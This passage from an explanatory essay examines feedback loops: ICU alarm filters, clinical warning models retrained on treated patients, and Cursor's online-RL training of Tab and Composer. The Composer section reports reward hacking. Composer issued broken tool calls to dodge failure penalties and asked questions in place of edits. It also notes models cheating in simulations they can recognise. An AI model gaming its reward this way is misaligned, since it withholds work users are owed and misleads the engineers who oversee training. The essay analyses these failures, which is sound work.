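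Van de Ruit's rules are similar. A blood-pressure or oxygen alarm was actionable if staff changed a relevant drug, fluid or ventilator setting during the alarm or in the next 30 minutes. Artefacts and readings less than 2 per cent beyond the limit were nonactionable. A breathing-rate alarm was actionable if another type of alarm occurred within a minute of it. The thesis excluded heart-rate alarms.

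Van de Ruit also considered using records of when staff silenced alarms, but rejected them because a nurse may silence an alarm either to stop a pointless noise or while treating the patient. Van de Ruit acknowledges that the thesis's labels assume staff responded to every actionable alarm, when they may have left some unanswered because of alarm fatigue.

So neither group used exactly the signal in the Etzionis' example, which was whether a nurse responded. A change of treatment is a better proxy for need than a nurse's arrival, since nurses also come for alarms that turn out to be nothing. But whether treatment changes still depends on how the ward works. Mosch and colleagues observed a unit where staff managed alarms ad hoc, with no established standard. Training also changes how staff react. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses who received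 a reminder tool afterwards responded faster and adjusted alarm limits to their patients more often. A filter trained on the same ward before and after such a change could learn to treat alarms from similar patients differently.

### A busy ward in invented numbers

These made-up counts illustrate how a staff shortage affects the labels. A ward has 1,000 oxygen alarms in a month, and 120 of them are for patients who need treatment. As in the Berlin rules, an alarm counts as actionable only if staff treat the patient in time.

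| Kind of alarm | Alarms | Patient needed treatment | Treated in time, normal staffing | Treated in time, short staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep drop in oxygen | 100 | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| Moderate drop in oxygen | 300 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Loose sensor | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When staffing is normal, 18 alarms that called for treatment get the wrong label, compared with 78 when staffing is short. Most of the 78 are moderate drops, because nurses who can't reach everyone go to the worst cases first.

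Suppose the filter silences any kind of alarm that was actionable less than 10 per cent of the time, much as the hospital assistant stopped alerting below a certain response rate. A filter trained on the normal month silences only the loose-sensor alarms, because moderate drops were actionable 16 per cent of the time. In the short-staffed month, that figure falls to 4 per cent. A filter trained on that month also silences moderate drops, which include half of the 120 alarms that called for treatment.

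The makers may not notice, since they would normally test the filter on the same kind of labels. In the short-staffed month, 42 alarms were labelled actionable and the filter silences 12 of them, so it appears to miss 29 per cent when it really misses 50 per cent. The test counts the filter as right to silence the other 48 alarms for patients with moderate drops who needed treatment and did not get it in time.

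Retraining can make the error permanent. If the ward returns to normal staffing after the alarms for moderate drops have been turned off, nurses on their rounds might happen to find and treat 12 of the 60 patients in time. The share of actionable alarms would again be 4 per cent, so the retrained filter would keep those alarms off, although the nurses would have treated 48 patients if they had heard the alarms. The same feedback loop kept the hospital assistant silent. The softer sound that Schwab and colleagues recommend would weaken the loop, because nurses could still hear every alarm and respond to some.

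A real filter works with continuous signals and many patients, so its errors would be less tidy. Its makers could also leave out data from months when the ward was short-staffed, or have experts check a sample of the alarms labelled nonactionable. Klopfenstein and colleagues suggest comparing their labels with annotations made at the bedside, but have not yet done so. Van de Ruit proposes that someone shadow nurses and label alarms as they occur.

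Better labels would not solve the whole problem. Nurses told van de Ruit that a cluster of alarms can be an early sign of trouble even if none of them needs treatment. The Berlin rules apply to each alarm separately, so every alarm in such a cluster would count as nonactionable.

### How well the filters work

The Zurich filter did well at a limited task. The best version, trained on 1,244 labelled alarms, identified 77 per cent of the alarms caused by artefacts and technical errors and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the genuine ones. Schwab and colleagues designed a neural network to need fewer labels. Trained on only 100, it identified 64 per cent at the same error rate.

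If half of the 697 alarms per patient per day were genuine, downgrading five per cent of the genuine ones would affect about 17 alarms for each patient every day. Many of those would need no treatment, but the study did not look at which ones did. The researchers also divided the alarms at random into training and test sets, so alarms from the same 14 patients could appear in both, and the filter might do worse on patients it had never seen.

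Van de Ruit's filter was meant to find actionable alarms, but it hardly beat chance. The best of four types of model, a decision tree, caught 48 per cent of the actionable alarms at its most sensitive setting and correctly classified 51 per cent of the rest. On a ward, it would hold back about half of the alarms labelled actionable. Van de Ruit blames the after-the-fact labels and the lack of clinical context, and judges the model unfit for use. The small number of patients may have contributed, and the test was stricter than the Zurich one because it used only patients who were not in the training data. We therefore can't tell from the two results how much of the difference comes from using staff reactions as labels.

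Published reports on alarm filters don't always give the most important number, which is how many true alarms the filter missed. *AI can significantly reduce ICU false alarms, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a filter from Massachusetts General Hospital beat all previously published methods on a public set of recordings, but doesn't give that number.

Some programs reduce the noise without learning from staff. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Coping with Alarm Fatigue in Hospital Environments*, by Fernandes, Miles and colleagues, presents a fixed rule that groups repeated alarms of the same type for the same patient into one notification. Because the rule is fixed, a staff shortage can't change it. On recordings from surgical patients in Adelaide, it removed up to 582 of 586 notifications. That number measures only how much less nurses would hear, and the grouping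 can delay some alarms.

### How close this comes to the example

None of these filters kept learning from staff on a ward. Schwab and colleagues trained and tested theirs on stored data, and Bergamin (2019) reported in *Fewer false alarms in intensive care* that the Zurich team was still considering whether to run a trial on current patients. Mosch and colleagues did their fieldwork before anyone had implemented or tested INALO. An approved related model that predicts cardiac arrest is a fixed device, according to *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*.

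These studies do not document harm from learned suppression. Their filters ran on old recordings, so they could not keep an alarm from a nurse. The deaths that Drew and colleagues and van de Ruit mention involved ordinary monitors.

The filter still lacks a steady supply of fresh labels, which the handheld devices planned in Rotterdam could provide. Nurses will be able to accept or reject each alarm on them. Van de Ruit suggests that buttons on such devices could also collect labels, but warns that busy nurses may forget to press them. If developers counted a missing answer as a rejection and retrained the filter every night, they would have built something very like the Etzionis' assistant, though van de Ruit does not propose this.

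The thesis instead recommends trying simpler changes first. Lowering the oxygen limit by 2 per cent would have prevented about half of the low-oxygen alarms. Lengthening the alarm delay by two seconds would have prevented more than a fifth of oxygen alarms, although the current monitors don't let staff set the delay. Two nurses thought the lower limit reasonable for stable patients they knew well, but risky for acutely ill or unfamiliar ones. Nurses on the unit already adjust the limits at the start of each shift, so they could raise the oxygen limit again for any patient who worried them.

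## Warning models retrained on the patients they helped

In the Etzionis' example the alerts stop because nobody comes, but a model can also stop sending alerts when staff respond to every one. Suppose a model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, a doctor treats her, and she recovers. Her record shows the warning signs followed by a good outcome. If the hospital later retrains the model on many such records, the model learns to predict good outcomes from those signs and stops sending alerts for them.

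### Thirty patients who recovered

Suppose 100 patients on a ward show a certain sign every year. Without treatment, 40 of them would deteriorate, and treatment would prevent this in 30 of the 40. A model trained on records from before the alerts began estimates their risk at 40 per cent, and it sends an alert whenever the risk is at least 20 per cent. Staff treat everyone it flags, so only 10 patients deteriorate in the first year. If the hospital retrains the model on that year alone, the new version estimates the risk at 10 per cent and sends no alerts.

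The 10 per cent figure is accurate for patients who receive treatment. But doctors deciding whether to treat someone need to know the risk without treatment, and the new records don't show it.

Keeping the older records in the training data delays the problem.

| Year | Alerts | Patients who deteriorate | All records so far | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | None | 40 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
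| 1 | On | 10 | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| 2 | On | 10 | 60 of 300 | 20% |
| 3 | On | 10 | 70 of 400 | 17.5% |
| 4 | Off | 40 | 110 of 500 | 22% |
| 5 | On | 10 | 120 of 600 | 20% |

The alerts stop in the fourth year, and 30 patients deteriorate without the treatment that would have saved them. Their records raise the estimate back to 22 per cent, so the alerts return. If nothing else changes, the model then sends no alerts in one year out of three.

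Unlike the hospital assistant, this model can recover without anyone's help, because a patient's deterioration goes into the record whether or not anyone sent an alert. But patients have to come to harm first. If doctors have learned to recognise the sign and treat it without being told, the records will go on showing a risk of 10 per cent and the alerts may stay off for good, which does no harm until those doctors leave.

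### What retraining did to a simulated model

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this process in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022; published in the Annals of Internal Medicine in 2023), using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions to Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They use the term label inversion for a record that changes because of a model, as when the model correctly predicts a death, staff prevent it, and the record shows that the patient survived.

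In the first of their three scenarios, a model predicted deaths among the Boston patients. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one, and simulated the hospital using it during the next. They changed a share of the deaths it had correctly predicted to survivals, then retrained the model. They tried shares from 5 to 75 per cent. The ward example matches the highest, since treatment there saves 30 of 40 patients.

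After each retraining, the researchers reset the cut-off to catch 90 per cent of deaths. A model that has become worse at telling survivors from patients who die must flag more survivors to catch the same share of deaths, so most of the damage was false alarms. When staff prevented just 5 per cent of the predicted deaths, one retraining lowered the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, from 0.44 to 0.27. Out of every 100 survivors, 73 would have set off an alarm, up from 56, which would add to alarm fatigue.

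This drop was unusually steep. Across all retrainings, specificity averaged 0.48, compared with 0.60 for a model that didn't influence care. In the published version, one retraining reduced the model's specificity by 9 to 39 per cent, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the ward example, so a hospital that left its cut-off unchanged might miss patients instead of getting more false alarms.

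When staff prevented half of the predicted deaths, average specificity fell to 0.41. Ten times as many rescues increased the loss only from 20 to 31 per cent, which suggests that something else, possibly neglect, contributed to the loss at the lowest setting. To represent staff paying less attention to patients whom the model predicted would survive, the simulation changed 1 per cent of the correctly predicted survivals into deaths. If one patient in ten dies, this changes about five records in every 1,000, roughly as many as preventing 5 per cent of the predicted deaths. However, Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect.

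One model's success can also worsen another model's predictions. In the second scenario, the hospital first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The researchers then trained a new model on records from that period to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in its training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When the first model's warnings prevented half of the kidney injuries it had correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. This time the model overestimated risk, so engineers can't assume that the error is always in the same direction.

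In the third scenario, both models ran at the same time and neither was retrained. When staff acted on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other model's prediction went out of date. If staff acted on three quarters of the warnings, the share of predictions that were both correct and still valid fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. Retraining would not help here, and the researchers recommend issuing new predictions after every change in treatment.

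### Predictions that come true because doctors believe them

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite feedback loop. A model wrongly predicts that a very ill patient will die. Her doctors believe it and give her palliative care instead of treatment, and she dies. Her death makes the prediction look correct in the data, so retraining reinforces the model's mistake.

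They simulated this with 31,269 intensive care stays from Beth Israel Deaconess, about 10 per cent of which ended in death. In the main experiments, every false prediction of death came true. The share of survivors whom the model wrongly predicted would die started at 20 per cent and rose with repeated updates. Without the feedback loop, a model updated every year did much better than one left unchanged, but with the loop it did worse.

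The most common measure of accuracy, the AUC (area under the curve), did not reveal the problem. It is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen survivor. If all the scores gradually rise together, the patients stay in much the same order and the AUC hardly changes, even though more survivors cross the cut-off.

The damage was worst when the researchers updated the model in single steps on only the latest records, the method closest to online learning. It was slower when they added all the older records, as on the ward, and when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. Adam and colleagues then simulated doctors whose trust fell as the model's false alarms on its original training data increased. This helped with one type of model but not with another. The second model's rising cut-off made it look better on the old data, so the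 doctors trusted it more.

In a second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues named this loop and examined what makes it stronger. When the model began by wrongly flagging 20 per cent of survivors, larger neural networks deteriorated much faster than a simple model, because they could fit the corrupted records more closely. At 10 per cent there was no clear difference. Frequent updates were harmful if the hospital discarded old records, but made no significant difference if it kept them.

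Both studies focus on the worst case, in which doctors always follow the model. The 2022 paper also explicitly excludes deaths that a correct prediction prevents, describing them as a different phenomenon that needs different methods. We therefore can't use its results to estimate how quickly the ward's alerts would disappear. A model at the same hospital could come to overestimate the risk of death for patients from whom doctors withhold treatment and underestimate it for those they save.

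### From simulations to hospitals

In all of these simulations, the researchers chose how often staff would follow a prediction and how often doing so would change the outcome. The simulations show that retraining can damage a model under those assumptions. They cannot show how many patients real alerts save, how doctors would react to a worsening model, or whether engineers would notice the damage before releasing a new version. Vaid and colleagues' retraining scenario also changed only the recorded outcome, whereas real treatment changes the later blood tests and vital signs that a model learns from.

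*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) stated that nobody had yet observed such loops in healthcare, though they had appeared in predictive policing. If a model sends patrols where police have found the most crime, they will find more crime there. Adam and colleagues' 2022 paper cites an analysis that found that the property website Zillow's overestimates of house prices inflated actual prices.

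Hospital cases are harder to interpret. One hospital temporarily turned off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19, according to ACP Internist, but the cause was a change in patients and care, not retraining on patients the alerts had helped. Outcome data is also limited. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* observes that most research on models that predict deaths in intensive care has focused more on the algorithm's performance than on what happens to patients afterwards. Without knowing how many patients its alerts have saved, a hospital cannot tell how many of its records the alerts have changed.

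### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Researchers call a prediction performative if it can influence the outcome it is about. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea to machine learning in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a two-step cycle in which engineers fit a model to data and using the model then changes the data. Researchers in this field look for models that still work on the data they help to produce.

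Repeated retraining may never settle on such a model. Suppose the hospital in the ward example retrains on the latest year alone. After a year with alerts, the recorded risk is 10 per cent, so the retrained model stops issuing them. The risk then rises to 40 per cent over the next year, and the model retrained on that year's data starts issuing alerts again. This happens with any cut-off above 10 and up to 40 per cent.

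Making the predictions come true isn't a solution either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that there are always predictions that match outcomes even after influencing them, but warns that such predictions are not always desirable. On the ward, the model could predict a risk of 20 per cent while staff treated two thirds of the patients, chosen at random. Of every 100 patients, about 7 of those treated and 13 of the others would deteriorate. The prediction would be right, but twice as many patients would deteriorate as when staff treated everyone.

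van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can even become more accurate by doing harm. In their example, a hospital wants to give fewer patients with end-stage cancer palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects. It uses a model to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

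Suppose that everybody received radiotherapy under the old policy, and 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours and 60 per cent of the others lived for six months. Without treatment, the figure for patients with fast-growing tumours drops to 20 per cent. The gap between the groups has doubled, so tumour growth now predicts survival better. A hospital that checked only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

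A helpful warning model can look as if it is failing. On the ward, the model predicted a risk of 40 per cent, but treatment reduced the share of patients who deteriorated to 10 per cent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's risk estimates are correct both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has made no difference to patients, because either their treatment stayed the same or the change had no effect. The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. They leave more complicated cases to future work.

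This makes a drop in accuracy an unreliable reason to retrain. It may mean that patients have changed and the model needs new data, or that the alerts are saving people and retraining on new data will make the model worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise the second possibility for a widely used commercial sepsis model that scored poorly in outside researchers' tests, but don't claim that it was the cause. To tell which is happening, a hospital has to look at changes in treatment and patients' outcomes as well as accuracy. Testing each new version on the same stored patient records, as Afdideh and colleagues did for sepsis, could also reveal the damage, provided the records date from before the alerts.

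### Mount Sinai's deterioration alert

A system at The Mount Sinai Hospital in New York avoids part of this problem by learning from doctors' assessments. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes the first test of the system's alerts, a trial with 2,740 adults on four medical-surgical units. For one group, the software sent alerts about likely deterioration to the patient's nurses and doctors or to a rapid response team of intensive care physicians. For the other, it created alerts but did not send them, and patients who met the usual criteria for deterioration still got urgent help.

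Patients whose teams received alerts were 43 per cent more likely to have their care escalated and significantly less likely to die within 30 days. They were also more likely to get drugs that support the heart and circulation, which the hospital takes as a sign that doctors acted early. But the researchers had expected the alerts to reduce escalations, according to *Real-Time Machine Learning Alerts to Prevent Escalation of Care* (2024).

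The result is encouraging but does not prove that the alerts saved lives. The unit that first admitted a patient determined the group, so differences between the units could explain some of the benefit. Staff knew which group they were in, and the pandemic ended the trial early. *Moving From In Silico to In Clinico Evaluations of Machine Learning-Based Interventions*, an editorial on the trial, adds that alerts direct resources towards some patients and away from others.

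The hospital has since introduced the algorithm on all its stepdown units, which care for stable patients who still need close monitoring. Every day, intensive care physicians visit the 15 patients there with the highest scores and recommend treatment. Mount Sinai says it continually retrains the algorithm on more patients, using these physicians' assessments as the "gold standard of correctness." The trial did not test the daily visits or the retraining.

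An assessment protects against label inversion because the physician makes it before the recommended treatment has had time to work. If she judges that a patient is in danger and he then recovers, the model still learns from her judgement that his signs were dangerous. On the imaginary ward, physicians who could recognise the 40 patients at risk would mark all 40, even though treatment would later save 30 of them. Vaid and colleagues similarly point out that models diagnosing a patient's present condition are immune to label inversion, because later treatment cannot change a past diagnosis. Matthew Levin, who led the trial, also co-authored their simulation.

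The physicians' assessments are not independent of the model, though. They visit a patient because the algorithm gave him a high score, which may make them more inclined to see danger. Adam and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that seeing a prediction may bias clinicians. They suggest recording a clinician's opinion before and after the prediction, but only for a random sample of patients, to limit the extra work. Treatment that nurses have already started can bias an assessment the other way, by making the patient look healthier than he would without it.

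A larger gap is the lack of assessments for patients who never reach the top 15. If the units hold 100 patients, 85 go without an assessment that day. Suppose the algorithm underrates people with an unusual infection. Their scores stay low, no intensive care physician visits them under this scheme, and the training data never include the judgement that would correct the error. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes a similar problem in medicine generally, where research on diagnosed cases shapes later diagnoses, so doctors can keep missing the kinds of cases they missed before. The hospital will find out if one of the 85 deteriorates, but Mount Sinai does not say whether such cases enter the training data.

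Because the number of visits is fixed, physicians see some patients with fairly low scores on a quiet day, which gives the algorithm a little of the exploration that the hospital assistant lacked. But on a bad day, the patient in sixteenth place may be in real danger and still not get a visit. The hospital could learn more by adding visits to two patients chosen at random from the other 85. Each of those 85 would have about a 1 in 42 chance of a visit that day, and the extra visits would take some of the physicians' time.

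### Recovering the risk without treatment

Most hospitals cannot send intensive care physicians to assess patients every day, so researchers have proposed other ways to keep successful treatment from misleading a model.

The most basic step is to record which predictions staff acted on. Vaid urged health systems to start tracking affected patients promptly, Michigan Medicine reports. Some of the necessary software exists. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe a system at Stanford that stores each prediction with the data behind it and later adds the patient's outcome. But a hospital also needs to know whether the prediction changed the treatment. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that proper tracking would require hospitals to stop using their models until they had better ways to deliver predictions.

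Even perfect records are not enough. If staff treat all 100 patients with the sign, the records can list every treatment correctly and still not show what happens to such patients without it. When Vaid and colleagues gave the model data on which patients had already had a prediction acted on, it relied too heavily on that information and did worse on new patients.

Hospitals could instead retrain the model only on patients it had not flagged. On the ward, this would keep the estimate at 40 per cent and the alerts on. But the estimate would also stay at 40 per cent if the sign became less dangerous, for example because of a new vaccine. In the 2020 study by Adam and colleagues, this method came closest to the result of removing all the corrupted records and no others. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, it did not fully restore specificity, and it reduced the already small proportion of deaths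 in the data.

Withholding some alerts at random would directly supply the missing evidence, but it would harm some of the patients involved. If the hospital withholds alerts for 10 of the 100 patients, 4 of them will deteriorate instead of 1. Ten patients also give a very rough estimate, with a typical error of about 15 percentage points. Reducing that error to 5 points would require withholding alerts for 96 patients, and about 29 of them would deteriorate when treatment would have prevented it.

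Such an experiment is easiest to defend before anyone knows whether the alerts help, as in Mount Sinai's trial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial at that stage, with caregivers randomly assigned to work with or without the model. Once a trial has shown a benefit, it is much harder to justify withholding alerts every time the model needs retraining. Adam and colleagues doubt that clinicians would accept randomisation, since they would lose trust in a model that treats two similar patients differently. In a silent trial, staff never see the model's predictions, so the predictions don't affect the patient records. But as Adam and colleagues point out in a later paper, this also means that a silent trial cannot reveal a feedback loop.

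The remaining option is to estimate the untreated risk from ordinary records, using statistical methods that take treatment into account. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour such models, which predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment decision. This method doesn't require withholding treatment from anyone, but its accuracy depends on why some patients went untreated. Suppose staff were too busy to treat 20 of the 100 patients and missed those 20 at random. About 8 of them would deteriorate, and the model would correctly estimate the untreated risk at 40 per cent. If staff had instead skipped the 20 who looked healthiest, perhaps only one would deteriorate. Unless the records showed how healthy those patients had looked, the model would put the untreated risk at 5 per cent and the alerts would stop.

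## A coding assistant that learned to suggest less and edit less

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published accounts of online learning in two products that people use at work. Tab, which suggests a programmer's next change to the code, learned to make fewer suggestions, as Cursor wanted. Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks on request, learned to make fewer edits, and its engineers had to step in and reverse this. Cursor gives its results as percentages without the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check them.

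### Tab learns when to stay silent

Tab's model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. If it is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that wrong suggestions distract programmers, and that sometimes their next action can't be predicted from the code. In those cases Tab should show nothing.

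Jain illustrates the training with the same rewards as in the hospital example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. The assistant should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor actually uses a more complicated reward, which it has not published. That reward also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

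The model chooses its actions partly at random. It has to be trained on responses to its current version, because responses to an older one reflect choices the current version might not make. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day. According to Jain, it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release one and collect the data for the next round of training.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. These figures suggest that Tab lost very few accepted suggestions by making fewer overall. If programmers accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old version, they would accept 32 per cent of the new version's 79, which is again about 25. Rejections would fall from 75 to 54. This assumes that both versions had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, which Jain does not state.

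Tab could still fall into the same feedback loop as the hospital assistant. In Jain's formula, the reward multiplies the effect of each action on the model, so a decision to stay silent, which has a reward of 0, does not change the model. But Tab has so many users that it would get 40 responses a day even in a situation that accounts for one request in 10,000, if it made a suggestion there only once in every 1,000 opportunities. At the same rate, an assistant on a ward with 30 complaints a day would send about one alert a month.

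A missed suggestion also does little harm, because the programmer can type the code herself. The same reward and silence are therefore much easier to defend in a code editor than on a hospital ward.

### What acceptance leaves out

Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion is only a proxy for whether it helps. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied acceptance in records from 535 Microsoft programmers using GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. They trained a filter to predict which suggestions a programmer would accept and tested it on stored sessions. The filter could have hidden 52.9 per cent of suggestions, 91.3 per cent of which programmers had rejected.

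Of every 100 suggestions, the filter would have hidden 53, including about five that programmers had accepted. Programmers had accepted 22 or 23 of the 100 in total, so the filter would have removed about a fifth of the suggestions they wanted. A stricter setting would have hidden 25.3 per cent of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7 per cent of those. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that lets programmers see a suggestion the filter has hidden.

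Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion also depends on what she is doing. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers had reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each moment, such as thinking about the code or checking a suggestion. A model with these labels predicted acceptance correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a model without them. A rejection may therefore mean that the programmer was busy, just as an unanswered alert may mean that the nurse was busy. Mozannar and colleagues add that a rejected suggestion can still be useful, for instance by giving the programmer an idea.

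They also found that a system that chooses suggestions by their chance of acceptance may choose worse ones. The first line of a long suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole, so the system can score higher by offering fragments. Suppose a function has seven lines, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being what the programmer wants, so that the chance of all seven being right is 48 per cent. With Jain's illustrative reward, the full function scores 0.23 on average and its first line alone scores 0.65, although the full function would save the programmer more work.

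To test this, the researchers took 164 short programming problems with known solutions. They cut each correct solution off at every possible point and had a model trained on acceptance data score the pieces. When the model was given only a description of the problem, its scores did not clearly favour any length. When it was also given one or more lines of the solution, the highest-scoring continuation was often very short. For more than 60 problems, it fell within the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was a single token, which is at most a word or symbol.

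This was a test on stored problems, and no deployed system learned from the scores. The researchers also caution that their model had seen only Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short. But the result shows why a higher acceptance rate does not prove that an assistant has become more helpful. Tab's real reward takes size into account, which could counter the bias towards fragments, though Jain does not say how size affects the reward or whether accepted suggestions became shorter.

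### Composer's broken tool calls

Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, reads files, edits them and runs commands, often in many steps. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding sessions, but the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In March 2026 they reported that Cursor was also training Composer on real users' responses.

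In each cycle, software turns users' interactions with the current version into rewards and trains a new version on them. Engineers then run the new version through a set of tests and release it if it has not become significantly worse. Each cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error, so we can't tell how much of the two smaller changes was due to chance.

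The same training also produced two cases of reward hacking, or gaining reward in a way the designers did not intend. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer uses to open files or run programs. Cursor's software discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward for failing.

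Jackson and colleagues write that Composer did this "deliberately," but training could produce the habit without any plan. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and a task has a 20 per cent chance of success. Valid calls then average −0.6, so training makes them less likely on tasks of that kind, and something else has to become more likely. Broken calls are a good candidate because the software discards those examples, so training never lowers their probability.

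The malformed examples that Cursor discarded came disproportionately from tasks where Composer would have done badly, so discarding them skewed the training data, though it may have looked like ordinary data cleaning. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data and giving them a negative reward.

Cursor explains that a single reward for a very long session may not show which decision helped or hurt. For Composer 2.5, a later version released in May 2026, engineers therefore added feedback at the point of the mistake. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, training inserts a short reminder of the available tools at that point and teaches the model to behave as it would with the reminder.

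### Questions in place of edits

The second case is closer to the hospital assistant's silence. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky.

Some of those questions were useful. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid editing too eagerly. With a well-designed reward, Composer would replace edits with questions only until editing became the better choice. Jackson and colleagues report that because of a quirk in their reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without intervention the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

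They do not describe the quirk, but an invented reward shows how this can happen. Suppose a question earns 0 and an edit the user rejects earns −0.25. The table compares two rewards for an edit the user keeps.

| Chance that the user keeps the edit | Average reward if a kept edit earns 0.75 | Average reward if a kept edit earns 0 | Reward for a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | −0.225 | 0 |
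| 50% | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.65 | −0.025 | 0 |

If the reward for a kept edit is 0.75, Composer should ask when it is 10 per cent confident in an edit and make the edit when it is 50 or 90 per cent confident. If the reward for a kept edit is zero, asking is better unless Composer is certain. A reward that ignored the user's time could have a similar effect, because each answer would make the next edit a little safer and asking again would carry no penalty.

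Cursor's engineers noticed the problem because they were tracking how often Composer made edits. They changed the reward function, and the edit rate stabilised. They have not published the new function either.

Measuring the quality of edits might have hidden the problem or even made it look like progress. Suppose 100 users make requests, 60 of them easy and 40 risky. At first Composer edits the code every time, and users keep 95 per cent of the easy edits and half of the risky ones, or 77 in all. If it learns to ask questions instead of editing on all the risky requests, users keep 57 of its 60 edits. The share kept rises from 77 to 95 per cent, but 20 fewer users get an edit they want. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether their figure for edits that stay in the code counts requests on which Composer made no edit.

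Tests before release can have the same blind spot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a test of whether the model refrains from editing when a user only wants an answer. A model that never edited anything would get a perfect score. That model would fail Cursor's main benchmark, where tasks require changing a median of 181 lines of code. But a model could still do well there while asking too many questions on other kinds of request.

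### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk with live users than in simulations, because the model can exploit every step between a user's response and the reward. But they argue that it is "harder for the model to get away with." In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will show their dissatisfaction, so their reactions to each attempted hack serve as a bug report.

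Some evidence supports this. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and try tricks in the simulation to gain reward. Training on real sessions removes that difference. The Indian Express reports that Cursor also found more reward hacking in Composer 2.5, which it had trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. However, automated monitoring tools detected those hacks, so cheating in simulations does not always go unnoticed.

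Cursor's two examples count against the claim, since both arose while Composer was learning from real users. Monitoring revealed the fall in edits. Jackson and colleagues do not mention complaints, which is understandable because a single clarifying question looks reasonable to the user who receives it. Only someone who compares many sessions can see that Composer has begun to ask too often. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they found the broken tool calls.

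Their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. If it does, they write, then increasing it leads to a better model by definition. But reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. Users' dissatisfaction can correct the model only if it affects the reward, and in the second case the reward did not penalize questions, whether or not the user minded them.

Users may also accept work that they would reject if they knew more or had more time. In a discussion of Cursor's method on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, one anonymous commenter pointed out that people sometimes accept a suggestion because fixing it would be more trouble. Training on such responses would favour code that is just good enough to leave alone, much as training on approval can favour chatbots that please their users. Another commenter wanted the reward to include whether the code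 was still running two months later and how many incidents it had caused. These are only opinions, but the second is hard to dismiss because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and many faults take longer to appear.

Jackson and colleagues expect this delay to grow as agents work alone for hours at a time. They think feedback will become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help with faults that users can see in the result, but code with a security hole that nobody finds for a year would still earn a good reward.

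### When somebody else bears the harm

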